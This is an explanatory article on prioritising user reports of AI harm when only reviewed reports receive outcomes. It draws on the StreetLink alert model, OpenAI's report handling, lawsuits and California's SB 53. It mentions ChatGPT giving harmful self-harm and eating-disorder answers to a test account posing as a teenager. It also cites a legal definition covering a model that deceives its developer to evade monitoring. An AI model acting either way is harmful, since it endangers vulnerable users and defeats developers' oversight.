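# Ranking user reports of harmful AI behaviour for review, and measuring the ranking when only reviewed reports get an outcome

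## How a review queue works and why most reports never get an outcome

Companies that run AI systems invite their users to report harmful behaviour, and some public bodies and researchers also collect such reports. A report is one submission by a user or a member of the public that describes harmful behaviour by an AI system or a harmful use of one. Some reports describe an answer that was unwelcome but not harmful, and others leave out details needed to tell whether they are right. People have to sort them, and when reports arrive faster than people can check them, a queue builds up and someone has to decide which to check first.

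A ranking model is one way to decide which reports to review first. The model scores each report based on its text and other details, and reviewers start with the highest scores. The aim is to find more real harm with the same number of reviewers. Checking whether a model achieves this requires outcomes, and a report only gets an outcome if somebody reviews it. In an overloaded queue, most reports never get one, and those that do are the ones that were chosen for review earlier.

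### From submission to outcome

Suppose a chatbot gives a user advice that encourages self-harm, and she reports it. She opens the provider's form, picks a category, describes what happened and presses send. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, followed these steps on OpenAI's form for users in the European Union in September 2025. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, its researchers had to choose a reason ("Violence and self-harm") and then a narrower category. The recorded features of a user report, written X, are everything the provider stores about it at this stage in a form that a model can use. They might include the text, category, time and product.

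A scoring model turns X into a number, s(X), usually an estimate of the probability that the report describes real harm. The reports are ranked by that number, and reviewers take the top k, where k is the review capacity, or the number of reports they can check in a given period. An organisation without a model chooses reports by rule or by judgment. Meta told its Oversight Board, which rules on appeals against the company's moderation decisions, that it weighs how widely a post has spread and how severe the suspected violation is, according to the decision text in the CYRILLA database. The way an organisation chose reports before the model is the existing process, and a new model has to improve on it.

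A reviewer then reads the conversation, if there is one, and may try to reproduce the behaviour before deciding whether the report describes real harm of the kind the organisation is looking for. This finding is the verified outcome, and it can be mistaken. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) distinguish outcomes that measure the wrong thing from outcomes that earlier decisions hide. Hidden outcomes would remain a problem even if every finding were correct.

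Reports below the cut-off drop out before this step, and they can close without anyone rejecting them. Under the Meta procedure, a report closes automatically if no one reviews it within 48 hours. The Oversight Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) describes a Facebook user who reported the same post three times in February 2023, and all three reports closed this way. Meta examined the post only after the user appealed and the Board took up the case, and it then concluded that the post broke the rules. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024) describes a similar case, in which users' reports got no priority for human review and Meta closed one user's appeal without looking at it. If the Board had not chosen these cases, Meta would have had no way of knowing that some of the closed reports were right.

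Outsiders usually cannot see where a report left the queue. OpenAI says in its help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it uses a combination of automated systems and trained staff to review reports about ChatGPT. It says in its policy page *Transparency & content moderation* only that its team "may review" flagged content. CCDH sent in 20 reports and received one reply in two weeks, which does not show how many of the reports anyone read.

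### What the records hold

Let D = 1 if reviewers checked a report and reached a finding, and D = 0 if they did not. Let Y* be the true outcome, which is 1 if the report describes real harm and 0 if it does not. Every report has a Y*, including those that nobody opens. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, use this notation and write the observed outcome as

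Y = D × Y*

Under the formula, Y equals Y* for a report that reviewers checked and 0 for one they did not check, whatever the truth. A zero can therefore stand for a harmless report or for one that nobody read, and an analyst who has Y without D cannot tell which. A case-management system that stores only "confirmed" and "not confirmed" loses this distinction.

Data have selective labels when the outcome (the "label", in machine learning) is known only for cases that an earlier decision selected. Lakkaraju and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their leading example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. The problem is older than the term. Doctors get a definite diagnosis only for the patients they decide to test. As Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer point out in *Target Recoverability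 under Selective Labels* (2026), medical statisticians have studied the resulting errors as "verification bias" since at least 1983. Lenders never see repayments on loans they refused, and they call their attempts to fill this gap "reject inference". *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists content moderation on social media, which is probably the field most similar to reviewing a queue of AI reports.

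D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, illustrates the practical difficulty with a lending project he once worked on. When the model would have refused a loan that the officers had made, he could check the repayment record to see who was right. When the model would have made a loan that the officers had refused, there was no repayment record to check. A review queue has the same problem. If a new model ranks a reviewed report lower, the recorded outcome shows what the model would have missed. But if it ranks an unreviewed report higher, there is no outcome to check, and finding neglected reports is a large part of the reason for building a new model.

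### Missing by accident and missing by decision

Missing outcomes are common in statistics and don't always do much damage. Suppose a server fault erased the findings of a random tenth of all reviews. The remaining findings would be a random sample, so the share of harmful reports among them would differ from the share among all reviewed reports only by chance. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random. In the notation above, D is independent of X and Y*.

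A milder assumption has the confusing name "missing at random". Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*, explain it with blood pressure readings in health records. Doctors measure older people and people with heart disease more often, and those people also tend to have higher blood pressure, so the recorded readings are too high on average. But if patients of the same age and disease status have similar blood pressure whether or not anyone measured it, an analyst can compare like with like and correct the average. For a review queue, the same assumption is that among reports with identical recorded features, the checked and the unchecked are equally often harmful:

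P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 0)

The assumption fails when the choice of what to check depends on something that is related to the outcome but missing from the data. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body mass index. A clinician may weigh a patient because they can see the patient is overweight, so among patients with otherwise identical records, those with a measurement are heavier than those without.

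Reviewers of AI reports can also know things that the data doesn't record. A reviewer may recognise a screenshot from an incident the week before, or may have heard from a colleague that a certain reporter is reliable. This is an unrecorded cue, meaning information that influenced which reports reviewers checked and bears on whether they are harmful, but is missing from the data. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) gives a medical counterpart, in which the doctor can tell how much pain a patient is in or how sick the patient looks, but the model's data doesn't include this information.

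Schubert and colleagues examine how a cue of this kind affects a model. Doctors send few patients with a normal-looking electrocardiogram (ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity) for invasive tests, and they choose those few for reasons such as alarming symptoms. Disease can therefore be common among tested patients with normal ECGs and rarer among untested patients with normal ECGs. A model trained on the tested group learns a pattern that doctors' choices created. The study's three models ranked tested patients well but ranked untested patients worse than chance. Because the untested patients had no diagnosis, the study used later cardiac events as a stand-in.

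In a queue of AI reports, outcomes are almost never missing completely at random, because the existing process tries to pick harmful reports and presumably has some success. The existing records cannot show whether X accounts for all of the difference between checked and unchecked reports, because they contain only the left-hand side of the equation above. This is why Bhaskaran and Smeeth call the assumption that X does so "fundamentally untestable" from the dataset alone. An organisation can, however, collect new data through random review, which means checking reports drawn by chance with known probabilities, whatever their score, so that nobody's impression of a report influences whether it gets an outcome.

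### A queue of 10,000 reports

An invented example with round numbers shows what is at stake. An organisation receives 10,000 reports a month and can check 1,000 of them. A simple text score, the only recorded feature, sorts the reports into a high band and a low band. The existing process leaned towards the high band but did not follow the score strictly, and last month it produced these records:

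| Band | Reports | Checked | Harmful among checked | Never checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2,000 | 800 | 320 (40%) | 1,200 |
| Low | 8,000 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 7,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 340 (34%) | 9,000 |

A team now proposes a new model and runs it on the same month's reports. Its top 1,000 all come from the high band. Reviewers had already checked 400 of these and found 160 harmful, but nobody had checked the other 600. Is the new model better than the existing process?

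The answer depends on which of several similar-looking measures you mean. For the existing process, "top k" means the 1,000 reports it sent to reviewers.

| Measure | Definition | Existing process | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hit rate at k | Share of the top k that reviewers would find harmful if they checked all k | 34% | Unknown |
| Reviewed-only hit rate at k | Share harmful among those of the top k that reviewers did check, leaving out the rest | 34% | 160 of 400, or 40% |
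| Confirmed rate at k | Number found harmful in the top k, divided by k, so that every unchecked report counts as harmless | 34% | 160 of 1,000, or 16% |
| Recall at k | Share of all harmful reports received that fall in the top k | Unknown | Unknown |

The gain, which is what the organisation wants to know, is the model's true hit rate minus that of the existing process at the same review capacity. The existing process's true hit rate is already known because reviewers checked everything it chose, so its first three rates are all 34%. The new model's first three rates differ from one another. Leaving out the 600 unchecked reports makes the model look six percentage points better than the existing process, while counting them as harmless makes it look less than half as good. Both figures are based on the same 400 findings. Wilde, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Recommendation and Risk Classification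 System for Connecting Rough Sleepers*, published both kinds of figure for their model of public alerts, calling them "precision" and "found rate". Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn in general terms that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may misrepresent true performance.

Recall is harder still to measure. Nobody can calculate it even for the existing process, because the total number of harmful reports includes those among the 9,000 that no one checked.

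The new model's 40% exceeds the existing process's 34% only because the model spends no reviews on the low band, where the existing process used 200 and found 20 harmful reports. That could still be a real improvement, but there is no sign in the records that the model orders reports within the high band any better than chance. Reviewers had checked another 400 high-band reports that the model leaves out of its top 1,000, and those also contained 160 harmful ones.

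For the new model's list to match the 340 harmful reports that the existing process found, 180 of its 600 unchecked reports (30%) would have to be harmful. The month's records don't show why reviewers skipped those 600. If they only ran out of time, the skipped reports may well be harmful about as often as the high-band reports they did check, and the model would find more harmful reports than the existing process. If reviewers glanced at the reports and moved on for an unrecorded reason, the share could be far below 30%, and the model would find fewer.

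## The model built for alerts about people sleeping rough

StreetLink lets anyone in England or Wales tell local support teams where they have seen a person sleeping rough. The charities Homeless Link and Broadway (now St Mungo's) founded it in 2012, according to Homeless Link's *StreetLink at 10*. Volunteers read the alerts before sending them on, and in bad weather the alerts came in faster than they could read them. In the summer of 2019, a team from Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme in which students and data scientists work for charities and public bodies, built a model to rank the alerts. Wilde, Chen and colleagues published the final account of the model in the journal *Data & Policy* in 2021. The account is useful because it reports how many outcomes were missing at each length of the model's list, and how many people the outreach teams found.

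### From an alert to a search

In 2019, anyone who saw a person sleeping rough could raise an alert by app, website or phone, marking the place on a map and describing the spot, the person's appearance and any immediate concerns. People sleeping rough could also send alerts about themselves. These self-referrals made up almost a quarter of all referrals, as Moisl, Albanese and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluation of the StreetLink project*, a study by the charity Crisis.

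A simple rule then flagged the alert as a possible duplicate if another had come from within 50 metres in the past week. (The 2020 preprint of the study gives the distance as 500 metres.) A volunteer confirmed or rejected the duplicate and looked for three things:

- a location that an outreach team could reach and did not already visit regularly
- evidence that the person had bedded down or was about to
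- a description good enough to find the person by

If the alert passed, the volunteer referred it to one of more than 300 local service providers, whose outreach workers went to look and reported what happened. An alert can be out of date after a day because people move. In winter, up to 1,000 alerts could arrive in a day, according to Warwick Business School's *Data Science for Social Good programme helps five not-for-profits mine data*.

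Between 2012 and 2019, StreetLink received 281,000 alerts. Volunteers turned 170,000 of them into referrals, and outreach teams found a person in 39,000 cases, which is 14% of alerts or 23% of referrals. Descriptions of the service use both percentages, which are easy to confuse.

The verified outcome comes from the outreach team's search. A volunteer who decides against referring an alert never learns whether anyone was there. The review capacity k is therefore the number of alerts referred, and the existing process is how volunteers choose them. A failed search is also weaker evidence than a reviewer's finding that a report is harmless, because the person sleeping rough may have left before the team arrived.

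### Two models and their labels

The team trained two models on StreetLink's records. The Positive Outcome Model predicts whether an outreach team will find the person within a week of a referral. The Referral Model predicts whether a volunteer will refer the alert, so it imitates the existing process.

StreetLink's database held 24 different outcomes, and the team translated each one into a label for each model. Wilde and colleagues give four examples, in which NULL is the database term for a missing value:

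| Recorded outcome | Did volunteers refer it? | Did the team find the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Person found | Yes | Yes |
| Person not found | Yes | No |
| Local provider did not respond | Yes | NULL |
| Not enough information | No | NULL |

The Referral Model has a label for every alert in the table, but the Positive Outcome Model has one only where volunteers made a referral and the local provider reported back. The Positive Outcome Model's training data therefore left out every alert that volunteers turned down. The team also removed alerts with unclear outcomes, such as when a local authority lacked the resources to handle the alert.

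Whether an alert gets an outcome depends on volunteers, who decide whether to refer it, and local providers, who decide whether to report back. StreetLink expected results within ten days, but Moisl and colleagues found that some local authorities did not answer its requests for updates. *Data Science for Social Good*, a 2019 project brief from the University of Warwick, reports that 75% of referrals had an outcome. The other 25% are unlikely to be a random sample, because when an authority never replies, outcomes for its whole area are missing.

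An alert can also have a NULL outcome even though the person was there. Volunteers did not refer alerts near known hotspots, because outreach teams already visited those places. A duplicate alert may describe someone whom a team found through the earlier alert, and StreetLink did not consistently copy that result to the duplicate. In both cases a search might well have succeeded but would have added little, so correctly predicting that a person is there is not enough to decide where to send a team.

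Wilde and colleagues proposed that StreetLink send the highest-scoring alerts to outreach teams without a volunteer reading them, and that volunteers work through the rest in order of score. StreetLink could also compare the Referral Model's scores with those of the Positive Outcome Model to look for promising alerts that its volunteers tended to pass over.

### What went into the score

The team built 270 features, or model inputs, from the 43 raw data fields for each alert. Some describe the alert itself, including the person's gender and age group, the length of each written description, and whether the alert came by phone, website or app. The team encoded dates as sine and cosine values, which place the months around a circle so that December is next to January. Plain month numbers would put them eleven apart.

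The team first ran software that picked out places and activities from the written descriptions. It then sorted these into ten place topics and ten activity topics using latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that tend to appear together. The place topics made sense (parks, hotels, stations), but the activity topics overlapped, so the team added its own word lists for sleeping ("tent", "duvet") and begging ("small change"). Outreach teams may not respond to alerts about begging, and Moisl and colleagues found that these alerts increased in the winter of 2016–17, when public alerts reached a record number.

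Other features count the alerts, referrals and successful searches in the surrounding area, within distances from 50 metres to 10 kilometres and over periods from the past week to the past 360 days. They also record how quickly the local provider usually responds and how often it finds people. These features are sensible for predicting the result of a search, but a well-described alert can get a lower score because the outreach team in that area has rarely found anyone.

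The last group of features describes the weather in London: temperature, wind, snow and the chance of rain. Wilde and colleagues conclude that weather is the most important characteristic for predicting an alert's outcome. But these features are the same for every alert sent on a given day, so on their own they cannot rank that day's alerts against each other. They can help predict which days' alerts will have better outcomes. That helps in a test that ranks a whole month's alerts together, but volunteers on a shift can only choose among the alerts they have already received.

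### Training and testing month by month

Both of the chosen models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the data and applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an alert's features. Both models have 10,000 trees, with at most five tests in a row in the Positive Outcome Model and at most ten in the Referral Model. Another method, AdaBoost, performed very similarly, according to the project's code page, the Alan Turing Institute's *Improving Systems for Connecting Rough Sleepers to Services Through Prioritisation of Alerts*. AdaBoost builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors. The team preferred random forests partly because they made it easier to see which features mattered.

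StreetLink changed how it collected data in December 2017, so the team used only alerts from that month onwards. The team first trained each model on alerts from December 2017 and tested it on those from January 2018. They then added January to the training data and tested on February, and continued this way up to February 2019. This gave 14 test months, and in each one the model ranked alerts newer than any in its training data.

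Delayed outcomes complicate such a test. The result of an alert from the last day of January may not arrive until February, and a model trained on that result would be using information from the month it is tested on. The team therefore left a one-week gap between the training alerts and the test alerts, and accepted only outcomes that arrived within a week. That window is short, so a person found on the tenth day does not count as a success for the model. Matt Harrison, a director at Homeless Link, told Warwick Business School that local services were taking two weeks to follow up a referral.

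The team compared thousands of models on these same test months. Published results for a model chosen this way tend to overstate how well it would do on new alerts, though probably not by much here, because the leading models scored similarly.

### Results at different list lengths

For each test month, Wilde and colleagues took the model's top k alerts and counted how many had led to a person being found. Their "precision" is the reviewed-only hit rate at k, and their "found rate" is the confirmed rate at k. Their "recall" differs from recall at k because it divides the count by the number of people found that month, which leaves out people nobody searched for.

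These are some of the published results for the Positive Outcome Model, averaged over the test months:

| k | Reviewed-only hit rate ("precision") | Confirmed rate ("found rate") | Share of the month's recorded finds ("recall") | Alerts with no outcome (NULL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 13 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 63 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 189 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 419 |
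| 2,000 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 870 |
| 4,000 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1,847 |
| 7,000 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 3,531 |

At k = 50, an average of 37 alerts have an outcome and 13 do not. Outreach teams found a person in an average of about 29.4 cases, which is roughly 0.80 of the alerts with an outcome and 0.59 of all 50. At k = 2,000, they found a person in about 626 cases, which is 0.55 of the 1,130 alerts with an outcome and 0.31 of the whole list. The gap between the two rates widens because the share of alerts with no outcome grows from about a quarter at k = 50 to half at k = 7,000.

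The ranking is clearly somewhat informative, since both rates are much higher at the top of the list than further down. Comparing the top of the list with the volunteers' work is harder. StreetLink did not rank its referrals, so nobody knows how often a team would have found the person for the 50 referrals the volunteers would have ranked highest.

The table's rows for large k probably describe mainly the busy winter months. Within any one month, the share of finds in the top k cannot fall as k grows, yet the published average falls from 0.683 at k = 3,000 to 0.662 at k = 5,000. The likely reason is that quiet months have too few alerts to fill a list of 5,000 and drop out of the average. Wilde and colleagues attribute similar jumps in their charts to the differing size of the months.

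The Referral Model looks much more accurate, with a precision of 0.95 at k = 50 and 0.93 at k = 1,000. Wilde and colleagues say this is because the volunteers' decision is simpler to predict than the result of a search. Referrals are also common, which explains part of the difference. Volunteers referred about 60% of all alerts between 2012 and 2019, so even a random list would have scored quite well.

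### Where the figure of 15% comes from

The main published claim is that the model raises the rate at which outreach teams find people by "at least 15%". Wilde and colleagues compare the model's found rate with StreetLink's average for the past year. They do not show their arithmetic, but their tables allow a close reconstruction. In the 14 test months, StreetLink averaged about 4,000 referrals a month, and outreach teams found a person in 26.5% of them. The model's confirmed rate at k = 4,000 is 30.3%, which is 3.8 percentage points higher, or between 14% and 15% more people found from the same number of referrals.

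The study also estimates that, with the model, outreach teams would find over 350 more people a month during the busiest winter period. The busiest month in the data was January 2019, when StreetLink made 8,867 referrals and outreach teams found 2,323 people. Fifteen per cent of 2,323 is 348, so the estimate is probably based on a similar month. It assumes that the model keeps its advantage on a list of nearly 9,000 alerts, but the model's confirmed rate had already fallen to 27.6% at k = 7,000.

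Wilde and colleagues expected the real gain to be larger than 15% because the confirmed rate counts every alert without an outcome as a failure. There were 1,847 such alerts at k = 4,000, and outreach teams would presumably have found some of the people reported in them if they had looked. However, StreetLink's 26.5% also counts referrals as failures when the local provider never replied, so both rates may be too low.

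Comparing hit rates also counts the volunteers' caution against them, because they were not trying to achieve the highest possible hit rate. According to the Alan Turing Institute's code page, StreetLink would rather send a team out for nothing than miss someone sleeping rough, so its volunteers sometimes refer alerts with incomplete information.

### Alerts that volunteers tend to pass over

Each model scores every alert, and Wilde and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other for February 2019. They divided the plot into four parts, using that month's actual numbers of referrals and people found to set the dividing lines. One part contains alerts with a good chance of leading to a person but a low chance of referral. They put these at about 20%, without making clear what the percentage is of, and suggested that StreetLink start with these alerts if it has resources to spare.

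Some of these alerts are probably less promising than they look. Wilde and colleagues point out that some were duplicates. Others were probably good alerts that volunteers had no time to refer in the busiest weeks, and a ranking model could help get those referred.

The Positive Outcome Model may also overrate some of the alerts that volunteers turned down. Alerts that volunteers were likely to refer had longer descriptions than average, so those they were likely to turn down must tend to have shorter ones. The only short alerts the model was trained on were ones that volunteers had referred anyway, perhaps because something else in the text convinced them. If so, the model will overestimate the chance of a positive outcome for the short alerts they turned down. The ECG models in the previous section made a similar error with patients whom doctors had not chosen to test.

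Alerts about women make up a larger share of this group than of any other part of the plot, though the study does not give the figures. Wilde and colleagues link this to evidence that women who sleep rough often hide for safety and so receive less help, and they present it as a reason for Homeless Link to check whether it reaches everyone equally. That seems right, but the records cannot show whether volunteers overlooked women whom a team would have found. The model's scores for women depend on the women volunteers did refer, and those they passed over may have been harder to find. StreetLink would have to refer some of these alerts to learn whether teams could find the women.

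One finding was useful even without a model. Harrison said that reviewers tended to downgrade alerts that did not give the person's gender, although its absence turned out to be a reliable sign of a good alert. Wilde and colleagues distinguish alerts that give the gender or age as "unknown" from those that leave the field blank. They suggest that a passer-by who answers "unknown" may be unable to tell because the person is asleep under a blanket.

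### What became of the model

Homeless Link wanted to use the model but, as Harrison said in 2019, needed to try it out first. Sifted, a news site about technology companies, reported that StreetLink would begin using it in London within months. Wilde and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the model was already being deployed on Microsoft's cloud service. They planned a year or more of randomised trials and observational studies to measure whether outreach teams found more people and whether StreetLink made decisions faster. Measuring speed was important because the test on past data could not do it, and because an outreach team that gets a good alert a day sooner may find a person who would otherwise have moved on.

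Neither Homeless Link nor the research team appears to have published results from any such trial, or an account of the model in everyday use. The Data Science for Social Good fellowship's page, *Improving outcomes for rough sleepers in the UK*, links to the study but reports nothing later. Homeless Link's review of StreetLink's first ten years covers the rebuilt platform of 2017 and the new branding of 2021 but does not mention the model. A trial may have taken place without anyone writing it up, but the 15% is still an estimate from past records.

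In December 2022 the government announced a new contract for the national service that removed the phone line and reduced the sorting of alerts, according to the Greater London Authority. Home Connections won the contract, worth £849,100, in May 2023, according to the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities' *Provision of Public-Focused Digital Service to Support the End of Rough Sleeping* (2023). The old app stopped working on 29 September 2023. Unboxed, the design agency that helped build the replacement, describes the work in some detail but doesn't mention a ranking model.

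StreetLink says its current national platform sends an alert to the local authority or outreach service once the sender submits it. Most of the country therefore seems to no longer have the volunteers' queue that the model was meant to rank. London is an exception because the Greater London Authority set up a separate service, StreetLink London, to keep the sorting step and the phone line. The London Assembly Housing Committee (2026) reported that StreetLink received 21,928 alerts from the public in 2024–25 and found 2,238 people as a result, or about one person for every ten alerts.

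## Where reports of AI harm go and what is known about their review

StreetLink could count its alerts, its referrals and the people its outreach teams found, but similar figures are hard to find for reports of AI harm. A member of the public can report AI harm to the company that runs the system, to a state office in California, or to a public incident database. These recipients check different things, and some have no duty to check the reports.

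### Reports to the company

OpenAI accepts reports from users and notices from people outside its services. According to its *Transparency & content moderation*, the company aims to review reports as quickly as possible and acts on content that violates the law or its own terms and policies. A report would therefore count as a positive if the content broke a rule, whether or not it hurt anyone, and a harmful answer that broke no rule would count as a negative. *Transparency & content moderation* does not give the order in which staff review reports.

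OpenAI's main page of figures, *Trust & transparency*, also doesn't show how many user reports came in, how many are waiting or how many were confirmed by staff. For the first half of 2026, it lists government requests for user data and the 126,597 reports that OpenAI sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States. The page links to separate yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act.

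The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires developers of "frontier models" to publish a way for people to contact them each time they release a new one. It defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers do not have to use a standard form, answer the messages or publish how many they get.

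A September 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate gives some idea of what users see after reporting an answer. Its researchers opened a ChatGPT account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. They picked the 20 most harmful answers and reported each one separately on 17 September. In the next two weeks OpenAI replied once, on 24 September, and did not say which report it was answering.

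OpenAI may have reviewed the other 19 reports that CCDH sent. It promises to tell people about enforcement action only "as appropriate", so a reviewer could read a report, decide against action and send nothing. The measures on OpenAI's list, such as closing an account or stopping someone from sharing content, also deal mainly with what users do, whereas the harmful text in this test came from ChatGPT. If OpenAI had used the reports to improve the model, the girl might still have received the same emails.

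A reviewer may also have treated the 20 reports as one complaint, since they all came from the same account on the same day.

### A warning that got a reply

A reply does not prove that anyone reviewed the report. On 13 November 2025 a woman in San Francisco emailed OpenAI about a ChatGPT user she described as her "ex-boyfriend and stalker", and she got a reply the next day. In April 2026 she sued the company under the name Jane Doe, alleging that it had done nothing to stop him. This account comes from her law firm's filing, Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), and its details are allegations.

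The man had used ChatGPT to write dozens of psychological reports about Doe, some with a numerical score for her character, and he sent them to her family, friends and business contacts. Doe emailed OpenAI's trust and safety team and its general support address. She gave the man's name and email address, described one of the reports and asked OpenAI to ban him permanently. Support replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that OpenAI was reviewing the information carefully, but she heard nothing more. The man later left her threatening voicemails. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

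Her lawyers also asked for an emergency order. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe’s Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) accuses OpenAI of refusing to intervene "despite repeated warnings". The court papers describe one notice from Doe herself, and the other signals came from an automated system and the man himself. In August 2025 the system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons", and OpenAI deactivated it. He appealed, and OpenAI upheld its decision the same day, then restored the account the next day and apologised for having deactivated it incorrectly. He also sent the trust and safety team several agitated emails, one of which linked to a report about Doe.

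If this description is right, OpenAI made three decisions about the same flag in two days. A database that kept only the last decision would list the flag as a false alarm, and a model trained on those records would tend to give similar accounts a low score.

Doe has no access to the man's conversations, so her case relies on what he sent her and on emails he copied to her. This evidence has gaps. For example, her lawyers write that a member of the safety team restored an account containing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", but the screenshot with that title dates from about 25 September, nearly four weeks after OpenAI restored the account. It cannot establish what a reviewer could have seen in August. In the request for an emergency order, her lawyers write more carefully that OpenAI took no action "she could see".

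OpenAI said that it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the answer Doe says she received in November, unless the company meant that it first learned of the situation from the message her lawyers sent on 8 April. Five days later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers the man's chat logs. The temporary order did not decide whether OpenAI had reviewed her report. Doe had to go to court to ask for the logs, which a reviewer would have needed to check her report in November.

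### An account that OpenAI had already banned

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, before taking her own life. The figures are from the police, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

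The case began with an automated flag, and OpenAI has not mentioned any user report. Flags and reports compete for reviewers' attention, but they provide different information. A flag points to a conversation the company already holds. Someone like Doe can describe what happened to her, but she does not know what the user typed.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains what happens after a flag. Trained staff read the conversation in context and look for patterns of behaviour over time. They may dismiss the case, give it a lower priority, take action against the account or pass it on for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The document gives no figures for these steps and does not specify whether user reports follow the same path.

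OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), described the handling of the Tumbler Ridge account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. Staff had considered whether the user had violated OpenAI's policies and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account for a violation, but they did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, the threshold for a referral.

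A person checked the account and answered yes to one question and no to the other, so training data would need a separate outcome for each question. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user who is planning violence may not mention the target, means and timing in a conversation. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. Training data would also need the date of each decision, because a model trained on the June 2025 decision would learn a standard that OpenAI no longer uses.

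OpenAI did miss the shooter's second ChatGPT account, which it discovered after her name became public. Its system for detecting banned users who come back had not caught her.

Outsiders tend to hear about a possible failure of review only after an arrest, a lawsuit or a killing. Most missed reports will never lead to anything so visible, so these cases can show that a company misses reports, but nobody can use them to work out how often.

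### California's portal

SB 53 also gives the public a way to report to the state. Developers and members of the public can submit reports of "critical safety incidents" confidentially through a portal run by the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, as described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The law requires the portal to ask for four things:

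- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A member of the public may struggle with the last item, because outsiders rarely know how a developer uses its own models. The second item excludes most of what users would want to report. An incident qualifies if death or injury results from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or from a loss of control over the model. It also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

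The remaining category is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must be one of a few listed kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Neither Doe's complaint nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting would seem to qualify.

The office must review reports from developers, but it only "may review" those from the public. The law sets no standard for confirming either kind. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The yearly report need not count reports from the public that the office never reviewed.

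Researchers cannot obtain these reports through a records request, because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. The office's page about the portal does not list how many reports have arrived, how many are awaiting review or what reviewers found.

### Public incident databases

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes two databases that take submissions from the public. The AI Incident Database uses a public leaderboard to encourage people to submit more. The other database is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository.

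Inclusion in the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository does not establish that harm occurred. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, so an allegation is enough. The AIAAIC Repository also includes events that could have caused harm but did not. Its definition covers only events that become public, which would exclude most of what people write in a company's report form.

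The databases also have limited means of checking a submission. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident databases are voluntary and draw largely on public information. They usually lack sensitive records such as an AI agent's written reasoning or its browser history. Someone checking a submission can compare it with news coverage, but that often won't show what the system did. The number of entries is also a poor measure of how common harm is, because it depends on what journalists cover and who chooses to submit.

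The OECD runs an AI incidents monitor based on news reports, and some researchers collect posts about incidents from X. The monitor's entry on Doe's lawsuit, *OpenAI Sued for ChatGPT's Role in Stalking and Harassment*, shows the risk of treating such data as verified outcomes. The entry classifies the case as "realized harm", and its summary, marked as AI-generated, states as fact Doe's allegation that OpenAI failed to restrict the user "despite repeated warnings". The OECD says the monitor's contents do not represent its official views.

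### How many incidents people report

Companies monitor their systems automatically, but Sidhu and colleagues argue that developers may be unable to detect some incidents themselves, especially those with diffuse effects, and must rely on reports from the people affected. Doe's case partly fits this description. OpenAI could have seen the man generate the reports about her, but he harmed her by emailing them to people she knew.

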